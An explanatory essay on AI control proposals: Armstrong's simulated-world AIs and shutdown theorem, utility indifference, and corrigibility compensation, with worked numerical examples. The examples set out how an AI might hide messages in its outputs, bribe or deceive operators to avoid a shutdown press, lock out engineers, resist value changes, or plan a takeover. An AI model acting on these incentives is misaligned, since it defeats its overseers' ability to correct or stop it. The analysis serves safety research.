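Chess programs show that a restricted agent can be extremely capable. A program that considers only legal moves, and judges them only by the positions they lead to, won't hack its opponent's computer or try to insult its opponent into making a mistake.

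Restricting the program's actions isn't enough without also restricting how it judges them. Suppose a player usually has at least 26 legal moves. It could assign each one a letter of the alphabet and spell out a 40-letter message in 40 moves, though it would probably play badly. A planner that considered how spectators would react might find this useful. The bridge AI could send much longer messages. Even if it could only submit a valid design, a one-megabyte design file could hold about eight million bits, more than enough for Hibbard's bribe in plain English.

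Companies have good reasons to want restricted agents. They don't want a malfunctioning agent to destroy their data or spend their money, and a programming agent that cares only about the quality of its code could be as useful as a human programmer. These reasons weaken as AIs surpass humans and people want to give them broader responsibilities. An agent that can think only about a toy world also can't work out how to prevent other people from building dangerous AIs, since that requires reasoning about the real world.

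A general-purpose planner may be hard to restrict even if its final output is narrow. To invent new concepts, it might need to choose what to study, set itself smaller goals and learn which lines of thought are productive. Critics argue that a system that could do this would also tend to notice that controlling its off-switch would help it finish the work. Others think an AI could come to want some limits on its conduct, as people want to be kind to their partners, and so keep those limits as it became more capable. But good behaviour in tests can't show whether a much more advanced AI would keep them.

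The agent could also hand the work to something that doesn't share its restrictions. *Embedded Agency* warns that a search through a rich enough set of possibilities may produce new optimisers with goals of their own. Suppose the bridge AI designs a bridge with a controller that works out what kind of world it is in before adjusting the cables. In the simulation, the controller finds only girders and traffic and adjusts the cables as expected. After engineers build the bridge, the same controller finds people it can manipulate and computers it can break into.

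Designers could reject every design that contains an agent, if they had a reliable way to detect one. Or they could require the AI to create only agents that also direct their efforts at the toy world and pass the same restriction on to anything they create. The abstract-world reply needs such a safeguard too, since an AI with no interest in our world would have no reason to care what its designs did here. The proposals for these safeguards did not include a method for building them.

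## Which simulated-world designs were given up, and which were kept?

Armstrong tried to design an AI that would want only the answers its own unmodified hardware could reach, but in March 2016 he reported in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* that the idea didn't work. He kept the idea of a simulated world, and in the same post he described a different AI, which shuts itself down when the real world interferes with its simulation. He later proved a theorem about when it would shut down.

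### The sealed room

Armstrong had described an earlier version by August 2015, in *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, and he included it in his index of proposals, *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015). The design starts with an extremely detailed computer model of a sealed room containing a simulated person with advanced cancer, a month's supplies, programmable surgical tools and equipment for mixing chemicals. The AI sends commands to the room, and its only goal is for the person to end up alive and free of cancer. Armstrong expected the AI to kill the person at first, by exploiting a loophole in the definition of "alive and not having cancer". Researchers would then tighten the definition and run the AI again. After a few rounds, they might have a treatment they could study and adapt for real patients.

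For this to be safe, the AI must have no preferences about the real world, including about later runs of itself. Armstrong suggested that researchers could achieve this by resetting the AI between runs, making it discount the future heavily, or programming the problem very rigorously. He also mentioned indifference, so he saw it as a possible part of a simulated-world design rather than an alternative to one.

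A commenter pointed out that the researchers keep giving the AI's patients cancer, so the surest cure might be to take over the real world and stop them. Armstrong replied that this was why he wanted to define the AI's motivation entirely in terms of the model and reset it after each episode. Resetting removes the AI's interest in future patients. But if researchers can change the present patient during the run, the AI still has a reason to influence the researchers.

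Other commenters objected that an AI with a fixed model couldn't learn, much as critics object to giving an AI a fixed set of concepts. One proposed compromise was to pause the simulation whenever it went beyond well-tested science, run a real experiment, and feed the result back in. This would make the AI more useful, but every experiment would bring information from the real world into the simulation.

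Armstrong had changed two other parts of the scheme by 2016. The sealed room required a nearly perfect model of a human being, and he considered it an open question what would happen with a worse one. In the later version, researchers can use rough models, as in his drug search, and learn from where they fail. The simulated patient also disappeared from his examples. Commenters had objected that a conscious patient might suffer terribly, which Armstrong admitted he hadn't considered. In his 2016 post, he advises against human-like minds in the simulation for a different reason. The AI might learn to manipulate them, and the same tricks might work on the people watching.

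### The design Armstrong gave up

Armstrong abandoned an idea that he had hoped would let an AI know about the real world without using that knowledge to choose its actions. The AI would look for the action with the highest expected u that a particular computer, machine A, could find. Because the AI would know that it was machine A, it could assume that machine A could calculate anything it calculated itself. This assumption would fail if the AI changed, because the new machine might find answers that machine A could not. The AI would therefore not try to modify itself.

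An AI that designed bridges on this basis would have no use for a second computer, because a bridge it could find only with extra hardware wouldn't count. Armstrong also hoped that the AI could continue working after the real world interfered with it, by keeping its knowledge of our world separate from its reasoning about the simulation.

This design is flawed because the AI's reason for not modifying itself is also a reason to stop anyone else from modifying it. Suppose engineers plan to install a faster processor tonight. Tomorrow the assumption about machine A will be false, just as if the AI had installed the processor itself. The AI therefore has a preference about what the engineers do, and Armstrong thought the AI might dedicate an isolated part of itself to manipulating the real world.

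A narrower rule might avoid this by forbidding the AI to modify itself while giving it no stake in whether it stayed unmodified. But the AI would then need some other reason to disregard the answers it found after an upgrade, and Armstrong didn't offer one. He left the failed idea in his post in case someone could use part of it.

### Shutting down when the model stops fitting

Armstrong kept the design that puts the whole AI inside the simulated world. He had suggested this for the sealed room too, because designers can define operations precisely inside a simulation. A program's rules describe the world inside it exactly, as long as the computer runs the program correctly, whereas ideas such as a sealed box describe physical objects only approximately, and our physics may be wrong or incomplete.

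The AI has a model of this entire world, including itself, and considers two hypotheses:

- **H1:** the model is completely correct.
- **H2:** random bits in the world sometimes flip.

It also has a button, B, that sends a signal to the operators and stops the simulation, including the AI. Its corrected utility function is:

u\* = r<sup>T</sup> · [(u | H1) + (2 | H2)]

Here T is the time at which the AI presses the button, and r is a discount factor slightly below 1. If H1 is true, the AI gets u, which lies between 0 and 1. If H2 is true, it gets 2, whatever it has built. In both cases it gets less the longer it waits.

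Suppose the AI has a bridge that scores 0.60 and could improve it to 0.70 in ten more steps, with r = 0.99. Waiting ten steps multiplies the value it gets by about 0.904. If it is certain of H1, pressing the button now is worth 0.60 and waiting is worth 0.633, so it keeps working. If it gives H2 a probability of 0.2, pressing now is worth 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.88 and waiting is worth about 0.868, so it presses. Assuming it learns nothing more about H2 while waiting, it switches from waiting to pressing once the probability of H2 exceeds about 15%.

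From our side, a flipped bit means outside interference. If an engineer writes a perfect bridge into the computer's memory, no rule of the simulation can explain it, so the AI becomes certain of H2 and shuts down. It would also become more confident of H2 if it found it had developed abilities that its model of itself couldn't explain.

### Would the AI provoke interference?

The reward of 2 may be a weakness, because even a perfect bridge is worth only 1. An AI that gets more in a disturbed world than it could in an undisturbed one might try to have its world disturbed, perhaps by bribing its users as in Hibbard's story. Armstrong thought he could probably improve the formula, but his 2016 post doesn't discuss this case. Whether the AI would try to cause a disturbance depends on whether it thinks its own actions can make H2 true.

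Suppose it does think so. As in the earlier example, an attempt to get someone to alter the simulation succeeds with probability 0.3, and the AI finishes with a score of 0.58 if it fails. Ignoring the small discount, the attempt is worth:

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 1.006

This is more than a perfect bridge. The attempt would be worth making if its chance of success were above about 1.4%, compared with 4.8% for an AI that simply values the recorded score. In this case, the shutdown payment makes the original problem worse.

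The AI might instead treat H2 as a fixed fact about its world, which is closer to how Armstrong worded it. Provoking interference would then achieve nothing, since the AI would believe that the bits either flip by themselves or never flip. It would still benefit from finding out which hypothesis is true. If it gives H2 a probability of 0.1, its best option without further evidence is to wait, which is worth about 0.751. An instant, free test would raise this to 0.770, because the AI could press the button at once if H2 turned out to be true. This small gain gives the AI a reason to experiment.

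Armstrong considered the danger of such experiments in *The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds*, where he called the undisturbed world W and the disturbed one W′. He imagined that heavy calculation might strain the hardware and make bits flip more often. An AI that could consider this true hypothesis might form theories about our world and test them, for example by placing something tempting in the simulation to see whether any humans reacted. Armstrong concluded that W′ should include only random changes that the AI's own actions don't cause. He also wanted to exclude the possibility that other complex AIs were flipping the bits.

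With this restriction, the AI has no reason to offer a bribe, because it believes nothing it does can affect the interference. It can still respond to interference. A single unambiguous bit flip is enough to make it certain of W′, even if it is wrong about the cause.

Armstrong also wanted W′ to describe real faults well enough for the AI to notice them quickly. If the hardware for one corner of the world is unreliable, an AI that assumes a single error rate everywhere will recognise the pattern more slowly than one that estimates a separate rate for each bit. He therefore thought W′ should allow for almost every structured process that could flip bits. But the AI must not consider a process that responds to the AI's behaviour, even if that process is actually flipping the bits.

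He expected designers to be able to test their choice of W′ before putting a powerful AI in the simulated world. They could introduce faults and measure how quickly the AI shut down. It would be harder to show that a more capable AI would never work out that its actions affect the operators, particularly if it had some freedom to invent new hypotheses.

### The shutdown theorem

In follow-up work, Armstrong proved that designers can set rewards so that the AI shuts down when it is confident of interference and keeps working when it isn't. In this version, the AI earns a reward between a and 1 on each turn, where a is greater than zero. Each turn of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is between 0 and 1. If the AI shuts down, it receives a special reward, R′, if the world is W′ and no further reward if the world is W.

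The theorem uses the function f(p) = (1 − p)/p, which is the odds that the world is undisturbed when the probability of interference is p. Take two probabilities, q and p, with q less than p. If

f(p) / f(q) < 1 − γ

then there is a reward function for which the AI always shuts down when its probability of W′ is above p, and never does so while that probability is below q. The theorem doesn't specify what happens in between.

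The proof compares the value of shutting down with the value of carrying on. When the probability of W′ is p, shutting down is worth pR′. Carrying on is worth at most pγR′ + (1 − p)/(1 − γ), which is what the AI would get if it learned the truth on the next turn, then shut down in W′ or earned the maximum reward forever in W. The AI therefore shuts down if R′ is greater than f(p)/(1 − γ)². When the probability of W′ is q, carrying on is worth at least (1 − q)a/(1 − γ), which is what the AI would get if it earned the minimum reward, a, forever in W and never learned anything more. The AI therefore carries on if R′ is less than f(q)a/(1 − γ). If the theorem's condition is true, designers can choose a and R′ to satisfy both limits.

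For example, let γ = 0.9, p = 0.99, q = 0.5 and a = 0.5. The limits require R′ to be between about 1.01 and 5, so the designers choose 3.

| Probability of interference | Value of shutting down | Value of waiting | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.97 | at most 2.773 | Shuts down |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | at least 2.5 | Keeps working |

With this discount rate and p = 0.99, designers could raise q to nearly 0.91 if they also set a close enough to 1. A lower γ would allow the two thresholds to be even closer, but the AI would discount the future more heavily. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten turns away counts for about a thousandth of its value, which is suitable for few engineering projects. Armstrong also gave a version in which the AI responds only after its probability has stayed above p for n turns. This replaces 1 − γ in the condition with 1 − γ<sup>n</sup>. With ten turns and γ = 0.9, q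 could be as high as about 0.98, but the AI would keep running for longer after something had gone wrong.

The proof assumes that the AI gets no ordinary rewards in W′, but the reward function that Armstrong wrote out at the end gives them in both worlds. In the example, an AI that is 99% sure of interference would get 2.97 by shutting down. It would never do so, because carrying on would give it at least 0.5 on every turn, for a total of at least 5.

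Designers could fix this by giving ordinary rewards only in W, as the 2016 formula does with u, or by keeping them in both worlds and increasing R′. If they raised the minimum reward to 0.9 and set R′ to 12, the AI would again shut down at 0.99 and carry on at 0.5. But it can get at most 10 in an undisturbed world, so it would now do better in a disturbed one. If it discovered that it could cause interference, it would have a reason to do so.

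Giving ordinary rewards only in W, with R′ at 3, has the opposite drawback. An undisturbed world is then worth at least 5 to the AI and a disturbed one only 3, so an AI that knew about the engineers would have a reason to lock them out. To remove both incentives, the designers would need to give the AI exactly as much reward in a disturbed world as it could expect from an undisturbed one, which is the aim of utility indifference. Armstrong's shutdown design relies instead on the AI believing that it cannot influence the interference.

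### When a solution leaves the simulation

Even an AI that always shut down at the right moment could produce harmful answers. In the same 2016 post as the shutdown design, Armstrong warns about this with the example of an influenza cure that later kills everyone.

Armstrong expected the AI to exploit its model from time to time. For example, an AI asked to improve a simulated economy might set interest rates to −1%. The researchers would have to decide whether this was a flaw in the model or a brilliant idea. If it was a flaw, they could correct the model and run the AI again. Otherwise, they could look for a way to get the same effect in a real economy. Armstrong thought it was generally unwise to study an AI's strangest solutions, but he considered it less dangerous here because the AI would have no interest in exploiting the researchers.

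Understanding how a solution works isn't enough, because it may also work in another way that nobody has noticed. The influenza virus did make people almost immune, but it also killed people. Armstrong suggested that the model could include a definition of death, so that researchers could check whether the AI was reaching its goal by killing people. This check would reveal the deaths only if the simulation ran long enough to include them.

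Researchers also can't make the problem disappear by repeatedly correcting the model. In his post on the sealed room, Armstrong warned that if they did too much testing and changing, they would end up selecting results by human approval. He didn't consider this safe, because the solutions that survived might be the ones whose faults people had failed to notice.

He had a related suggestion for detecting agents inside a solution, such as a bridge controller with goals of its own. Researchers should ask the AI whether the simulation contained such an agent and, if the answer was yes, change the simulation and try again. He advised against making the absence of agents part of the AI's goal, because the AI could then look for an agent that the researchers' imperfect definition missed. It would have no reason to get around a question. This is a clever way to avoid a bad incentive, but repeating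 the process many times would favour agents that the definition doesn't cover.

Armstrong advised keeping the simulated world very different from ours, which would reduce these dangers. But even a defender of abstract worlds found it hard to imagine a virtual world similar enough to the real one for solutions found there to work in ours.

### Cruder versions and test worlds

Armstrong also proposed a design that doesn't need the AI to detect interference. In *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, as in Hibbard's answer to the bribe, the AI's utility stops at a fixed time and people look at the output only afterwards. The operators confine the AI physically until that time and then turn it off. To reinforce the cut-off, the designers can multiply the AI's utility by 1 if some event erases the output and by 0 otherwise. Its utility then depends only on cases in which nobody will read the output,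 so it has no reason to write anything manipulative.

This version loses the shutdown design's advantage of letting people watch the AI while it works. If they looked early, they might decide to intervene, and the AI would have a reason to influence that decision. Armstrong also admitted that the design isn't robust to small mistakes. An AI that cares even slightly about what happens after the deadline might add a manipulative message to its output if doing so had no downside for it. Designers could limit the size of the output or erase the record of the run, but he regretted that these additions made the idea less simple.

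Other proposals use simulated worlds without trying to confine an AI's goals to them. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, the main safeguard is the operators' control over what the AI knows. The operators can also see almost everything in the virtual world and listen to an AI's inner monologue. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* describes a way to test whether an agent that has come to dominate a simulated world treats others well. When the simulation ends, operators copy out the other agents, including the dead ones, and let them choose which world to live in next. If they choose the dominant agent's world, that agent has presumably treated others well.

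This is closer to Hibbard's plan for testing utility functions than to Armstrong's plan for getting useful answers. Armstrong warned against checking that an AI behaves well in a virtual world and then letting it act in ours, because the two worlds are too different. But he thought researchers could use virtual worlds to learn some of the ways AIs might misbehave.

Research on test worlds has continued. Researchers use world models to test AI agents before deployment, but accurate models can require so much computing power that they severely limit the scope and depth of the tests. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) looked for ways to simplify these models that would work for any agent, and found a fundamental trade-off between how efficient a world model is and how easily people can interpret it.

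## How does utility indifference work?

Utility indifference gives the two outcomes of a chosen event the same expected value. In principle, designers can do this without understanding the rest of the agent's values.

Armstrong developed utility indifference in 2010 for an AI whose operator is ready to destroy it with explosives. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, cooperation at 0.5, and failure or destruction at 0. If it takes control of the operator first, its takeover has a 0.98 probability of success. If it leaves the operator alone, its plan is simpler and would succeed with probability 0.99 if there were no explosives. But the operator would almost certainly detonate them, so the AI does better to take control of the operator first.

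Now suppose the AI values an explosion at 1, the same as the takeover that the explosion prevents. Leaving the operator alone is then worth 0.99, while taking control of the operator is still worth 0.98. The AI chooses the simpler plan of leaving the operator alone, and the operator blows it up. The correction is meant to ensure that the explosives still work if the AI turns on people, but it doesn't stop the AI from doing so.

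Designers can't write the number 1 into a real system without knowing how much the system values a takeover. Armstrong pointed out that if they knew that, they would want to set the value to zero or minus infinity instead. He wanted a method that works for utility functions too complicated for people to understand, so he proposed connecting the explosives to a random event, X, with two possible results. For example, the operator's button could trigger a quantum measurement that almost always gives a 1, which sets off the explosives, and very rarely gives a 0, which doesn't. The designers then only have to make the AI value X = 1 as much as X = 0.

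### The correction

Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to the moment of X, and call this group E. It splits into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Let U(E₁) be the expected utility of E₁ if X = 1, and U(E₀) the expected utility of E₀ if X = 0. The corrected utility function, v, is:

- v = u in worlds where X = 0, and in worlds where the measurement never happens
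- v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀) in worlds where X = 1

The amount added, U(E₀) − U(E₁), is the compensation term. Because it is the same for every world in E₁, a proof that the two branches have equal expected value takes only three lines. V stands for the expected value of v:

V(E₁) = the average over E₁ of [u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)]

= U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

= U(E₀) = V(E₀)

For example, suppose that X = 1 leads to one of two equally likely worlds, worth 1 and 3, and that the worlds where X = 0 are worth 10 on average. The average for X = 1 is 2, so the compensation term is 8, and the two worlds become worth 9 and 11. Before the correction, the AI could raise its expected utility from 6 to 9.2 by cutting the probability of X = 1 from 0.5 to 0.1. After the correction, its expected utility is 10 regardless of the probability of X = 1. The AI still prefers the world worth 11 to the world worth 9, so if X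 = 1 happens, it will behave as it would have without the correction.

The AI is indifferent only to the result of the measurement. It could still care whether the measurement takes place, since v gives worlds without a measurement their original utility. But the AI values any history that includes the measurement as if the result were going to be 0. It therefore has a reason to prevent the measurement only if the measurement lowers its utility even when the explosives don't go off.

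A single compensation term for all histories would be simpler, but new information could end the AI's indifference. For example, suppose there are four equally likely worlds. The two with X = 0 are worth 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 are both worth 0. Adding 1 to the value of each X = 1 world makes both averages 1. If the AI then learns, before the measurement, that one world from each pair is ruled out, it could be left with an X = 0 world worth 2 and an X = 1 world worth 1. It would then have a reason to influence the result toward X = 0.

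Grouping worlds by their history avoids this problem. Two worlds in the same group are indistinguishable until X happens, so nothing the AI learns before then can rule out only one of them. Armstrong proved that an AI maximising v will therefore make the same decisions before X, whatever the probability that X = 1.

### Why Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement

The proof works only if both results remain possible. To calculate U(E₀), the AI adds up the utilities of the worlds in E₀, weighted by their probabilities, and divides by the total probability of E₀. If the AI discovers in advance that X can't be 0, it has to divide zero by zero. Depending on the program, this could cause an error, which Armstrong considered an extra point of failure. The designers can't avoid the problem by making the explosives certain to go off, because they need the rare X = 0 worlds to calculate the compensation.

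A coin that somebody has already tossed and hidden under a cup would be a poor choice for X. The result is random only because the AI doesn't know it yet, and a clever AI might find out. A quantum measurement that nobody has made yet is much harder to predict. Armstrong thought a coin toss in a chaotic environment might also work.

He also wanted the probability of X = 1 to stay constant. This lets the AI use a rough correction before it has distinguished every possible history, then refine it later without making the earlier calculation wrong. Suppose two histories are equally likely, and X = 0 is worth 4 after one and 10 after the other. If the probability of X = 1 is the same after both, each result is worth 7 on average under v, so correcting the two histories together agrees with correcting them separately.

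People can use the same fact to check the AI. Even if they understand its utility function only roughly, they can pick any set of histories and see whether X = 1 and X = 0 have the same average value. This check would fail if the probability of X = 1 were 0.9 after the first history and 0.1 after the second. The averages would then be 4.6 for X = 1 and 9.4 for X = 0, even though v was correct for each history.

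### Applying the correction to a real system

People probably can't sort every possible world into groups by its history. An AI would be much better at this, but it could be dangerous to let it do this while it was also changing itself and its view of the world. Armstrong hoped that designers could put the correction in a separate piece of code, a filter that turns u into v. The filter is much simpler than u, so people might be able to check it.

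Designers might have the complete code for u and still be unable to predict what a very capable AI would do to maximise it, so they could still need a filter. Some critics have objected that designers don't need a filter if they know u and can't apply one if they don't. This objection is stronger for a system that has learned its values from examples, because there may be no separate piece of code that calculates u.

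An AI that improves itself might also replace its utility function. Filtering v again leaves it unchanged because its two branches are already equal, so designers could test any replacement by checking whether the filter changes it. Armstrong expected the AI to choose replacements that pass this test unless it had a special reason not to, such as another agent threatening to blow up AIs that pass. But he warned that this isn't guaranteed. The AI might also increase the value of turning against its operators in worlds where the measurement never happens, and the filter doesn't correct that change.

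### Compensation for a shutdown

An ordinary off-switch creates a problem similar to the detonator's. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, used a shutdown button as a small test case for corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its operators and not to undermine it. In their model, the agent takes a first action, a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. One utility function, u<sub>N</sub>, describes its normal work, and another, u<sub>S</sub>, rewards it for shutting down.

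The aim was to combine a utility function for normal work with one for shutting down, so that the agent would switch from the first to the second when its shutdown button was pressed. The agent should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and it should build other agents only if they would also obey the button.

The simplest approach is to give the agent a fixed score, c, for shutting down. Suppose the bridge AI from the earlier examples expects a score of 0.60 if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that the engineers will press the button. It can cut this chance to 0.1 by deceiving them, but the effort reduces its score to 0.58. Its expected score is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5c if it works honestly and 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1c if it deceives them. The AI therefore deceives the engineers if c is below 0.555. If it could instead use the same effort to raise the chance of a press to 0.9,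 it would do so when c was above 0.605.

The easier manipulation becomes, the narrower the safe range gets. If the AI gives up nothing by manipulating, c has to be exactly 0.60. Setting c too high could be very dangerous, because an AI that can't reach the button itself might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it. Even a well-chosen payoff may stop being suitable later. If the AI finds a way to reach 0.70, a payoff of 0.60 is too low, and deceiving the engineers becomes worthwhile.

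Soares and colleagues therefore adapted Armstrong's method to adjust the payoff automatically:

- v = u<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button
- v = u<sub>S</sub> + f(a₁) if somebody presses it

f(a₁) = E[u<sub>N</sub> | no press; a₁] − E[u<sub>S</sub> | press; a₁]

Here E is the expected value after the first action, given a press or no press. The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected from its normal work, so it has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the second term removes what it would gain by shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

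This definition isn't circular, even though the expected values depend on the agent's second action, which depends on v. The term f(a₁) is already fixed when the agent chooses its second action, and adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which is best. So after a press, the agent maximises u<sub>S</sub>.

Suppose u<sub>S</sub> gives the bridge AI 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. If it has worked honestly, f(a₁) is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. If the engineers then press the button, it gets 0.60 by shutting down and −0.40 by refusing, so it shuts down. If it has deceived the engineers, it can expect 0.58 whether or not they press the button. Its expected utility is therefore 0.02 lower than if it had worked honestly, however much the deception reduces the chance of a press.

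In general, the agent values each first action by the utility it expects from its normal work if nobody presses the button. Until someone presses it, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises u<sub>N</sub> and is certain nobody will.

This shutdown formula has only one compensation term for each first action, averaged over everything that could follow, whereas Armstrong's original correction has a separate term for each history right up to X. The agent can also influence the programmers' decision, unlike the result of a quantum measurement. Soares and colleagues showed that this gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed after bad news. They also found that it would give up no utility to make the machines it builds obey the button.

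Researchers have kept looking for other solutions. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is meant to satisfy all the requirements in *Corrigibility*, but it needs an extension for agents that build other agents. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction is still an unsolved problem.

### Events the agent can rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, grouped the methods developed by then according to what they are meant to achieve:

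- Event-dependent rewards: the agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no incentive to change the event's probability.
- Effective disbelief: the agent behaves as if an event could never happen.
- Seamless transition: the agent pursues one goal until a certain time and then another, without trying to prevent or hasten the change.

An event is riggable if the agent's actions can change its probability, and unriggable if they can't. The result of a quantum measurement is normally unriggable, but an operator's decision to press a button is riggable if the agent can talk to the operator.

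Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the problem with a robot at a concert venue. Half the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and the robot can guess from their appearance with two-thirds accuracy. It can give a person a wristband marked "18 AND OVER", refuse one, or check the person's ID. It loses 1 for each ID it checks. A human also checks 1% of the people and corrects any mistakes, and the robot loses 1 for each correction. Later, the same robot works at the bar, where it gets 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

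Each set of rewards works well on its own. If only the door rewards counted, the robot would give wristbands to the people who looked old enough. If only the bar rewards counted, it would serve only people with wristbands. But a robot that gets both has a reason to give wristbands to teenagers so that it can sell them drinks.

If the robot assesses people honestly, half of them get wristbands and it loses 1 for a correction 1 time in 300, so it can expect 1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300 per person, or about 0.50. If it gives everyone a wristband, the human corrects 1 in 200 and the robot sells a drink to each of the others, so it can expect 199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100 per person, almost twice as much. If it checks everybody's ID, it loses an average of 1/2 per person.

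### Rewards that the robot can't rig

One solution is a policy counterfactual, a reward that depends on what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, or rule for choosing actions. For the robot, the default could be to check every ID. Under that policy, a person would have a wristband if and only if they were old enough to drink. The robot therefore gets 1 for serving an adult and loses 1 for serving a teenager, whatever it did with the wristbands. It doesn't have to check any IDs, because the default policy only defines the reward. Its reward for serving someone depends on their age, which it still has to guess but can't change.

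A disadvantage of this method is that people can't use the actual event to control the agent. Suppose an adult is already drunk, so a manager takes away his wristband. The robot would still get a reward for serving him, because he would have had a wristband under the default policy.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual gives people more control. The designers choose two unriggable events, one that can happen only if X happens and another that can happen only if it doesn't. The agent's reward depends on these events, but its behaviour will be guided by what it sees of X as long as it can't tell the events apart from X and its absence. For the robot, the events could be "the human checks an adult" and "the human checks a teenager". After a human check, adults always have a wristband and teenagers never do.

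The robot now gets 1 for serving an adult the human has checked, loses 1 for serving a teenager the human has checked, and gets nothing for serving anyone else. Giving out extra wristbands doesn't change who gets checked or how old they are. At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know whether the human has checked a particular person, so it serves people with wristbands and refuses people without them, as the designers intended.

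*The best value indifference method so far* describes a version of this method for a button that changes an agent's goal. Very rare quantum events either force the button down or prevent anyone from pressing it, and the agent cares only about worlds where one of these events happens. The agent gains nothing by persuading people to press the button, because persuasion doesn't affect the quantum events. But someone who finds that the button won't move may behave very differently from someone who has decided not to press it.

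Designers could avoid relying on rare events by adjusting how often pressing a button changes the agent's goal. In an example from *Translation counterfactual*, an AI pursues one reward if a human presses a button and another if the human doesn't. Each reward initially has a probability of 1/2. The AI then does something that raises the chance of a press to 3/4. To cancel this out, the designers make it pursue the "no press" reward in a third of the cases where the human presses the button, which keeps the probability of each reward at 1/2. The AI's beliefs remain accurate, but the human no longer always gets the behaviour the button is supposed to select.

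### Behaving as if something were impossible

Effective disbelief means behaving as if an event were impossible because the agent's reward is fixed if the event happens. For example, a gambler who is convinced that a coin will land tails should accept a bet on tails at any odds. So should a gambler who knows the coin is fair but will get a fixed amount if it lands heads, whatever he does, because losing the bet would not change what he gets.

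Let Z be the event that the agent should ignore, and c the constant reward it gets if Z happens. The value of a policy is:

P(Z) · c + (1 − P(Z)) · (the policy's expected reward if Z doesn't happen)

If Z is unriggable, P(Z) is the same for every policy. So whatever c is, the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward if Z doesn't happen. But if the agent could change P(Z), a high c would give it a reason to make Z happen, and a low c would give it a reason to prevent Z.

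To apply this to the robot, the designers can let Z be the event that the human doesn't check a person's ID, and count the robot's rewards only when Z doesn't happen. The robot then acts as if the human were going to check everyone. Honest assessment is worth 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 per checked person, since the robot sells drinks to half of the people checked and misjudges the ages of a third. Giving everyone a wristband is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

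Designers could get the same behaviour by making the agent believe that Z is impossible. A participant in the discussion in *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* objected that changing an agent's utility function is very different from changing its expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that the two changes lead to the same choices if Z is unriggable. However, an agent with the false belief may have trouble if Z happens because, unlike an agent with a constant reward, it didn't know that Z was possible.

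Armstrong's original correction also makes the AI behave before X as if the result would be 0. But if the result is 1, the AI still prefers some later outcomes to others, such as the world worth 11 to the one worth 9. An agent with a constant reward would have no preferences after Z, because nothing it did could change its reward.

### Changing an agent's goal

An agent may resist a change in its goal even if its designers intend it to learn better values. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and considers it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can ask which is right, and it has worked out that the answer will be cakes. If it asks, it will bake a cake, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so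 it avoids asking.

To remove this incentive, the designers can compensate the agent for the change. *Proper value learning through indifference* compares this with persuading somebody to donate to a different charity. Suppose you give £10 a day to your favourite charity, and I want you to give it to another that you consider a tenth as effective. You would value that £10 donation as much as £1 to your favourite. If I give your favourite charity £9 in return, you lose nothing by switching.

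For an agent that is going to change from reward R to reward R′, Armstrong and O'Rourke define the compensation as:

C = (the most R it could have expected without the change) − (the R′ it expects after the change)

The agent gets C when its goal changes from R to R′. If it has done something beforehand to increase its future R′, C falls by the same amount, so it gains nothing from preparing for its new goal. It therefore maximises R until the change, as if it expected to go on doing so, and then maximises R′.

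The designers must subtract the value of the new goal as measured by the new reward. Suppose the new reward, R′, is always 10 less than the old reward, R. The change shouldn't matter, because both rewards lead to the same behaviour. But if the designers subtracted the R that the agent would get after the change, the compensation would be zero, so the agent would expect to lose 10 and try to prevent the change.

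If the concert robot changes from its door rewards to its bar rewards after giving out wristbands, the compensation cancels any profit from extra drinks. At the door, it considers only the cost of corrections, which is lower if it is honest. All the methods remove its reason to give everyone a wristband:

| How the designers set the reward | Honest assessment | Wristbands for everyone |
|---|---|---|
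| Door and bar rewards added together | 149/300 | 99/100 |
| Policy counterfactual | 50/300 | 49/300 |
| Causal counterfactual or effective disbelief | 1/600 | 0 |
| Seamless transition | −1/300 | −1/200 |

The amounts in different rows aren't comparable, because each row uses a different reward. For example, the third row is so low because only 1 person in 100 counts.

Compensation can also stop an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* treats an interruption as a change in the agent's policy while its reward stays the same. The compensation is the difference between the reward the agent expects under the old policy and under the new one. Some learning programs don't need compensation because they estimate the value of the best available actions, whatever they actually do next. Interruptions don't change those estimates, so the programs don't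 learn to avoid them.

A weakness of seamless transition is that the agent has no reason to preserve the code that provides the compensation, since it would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested subtracting very slightly less than the full value of the new reward. The agent would then have a small reason to keep the compensation, and would probably still behave as intended.

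These methods also depend on the agent's world-model, which is how it predicts the observations and rewards that follow from its actions. If the world-model is wrong, the designers have to calculate the correction using the agent's expectations. For example, suppose they raise the average value of the X = 1 worlds to 10, but the agent expects 12 if X = 0. It will still have a reason to make X = 0 more likely, even if the true average for the X = 0 worlds is 10.

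## How would indifference remove the incentive to reach outside a simulation?

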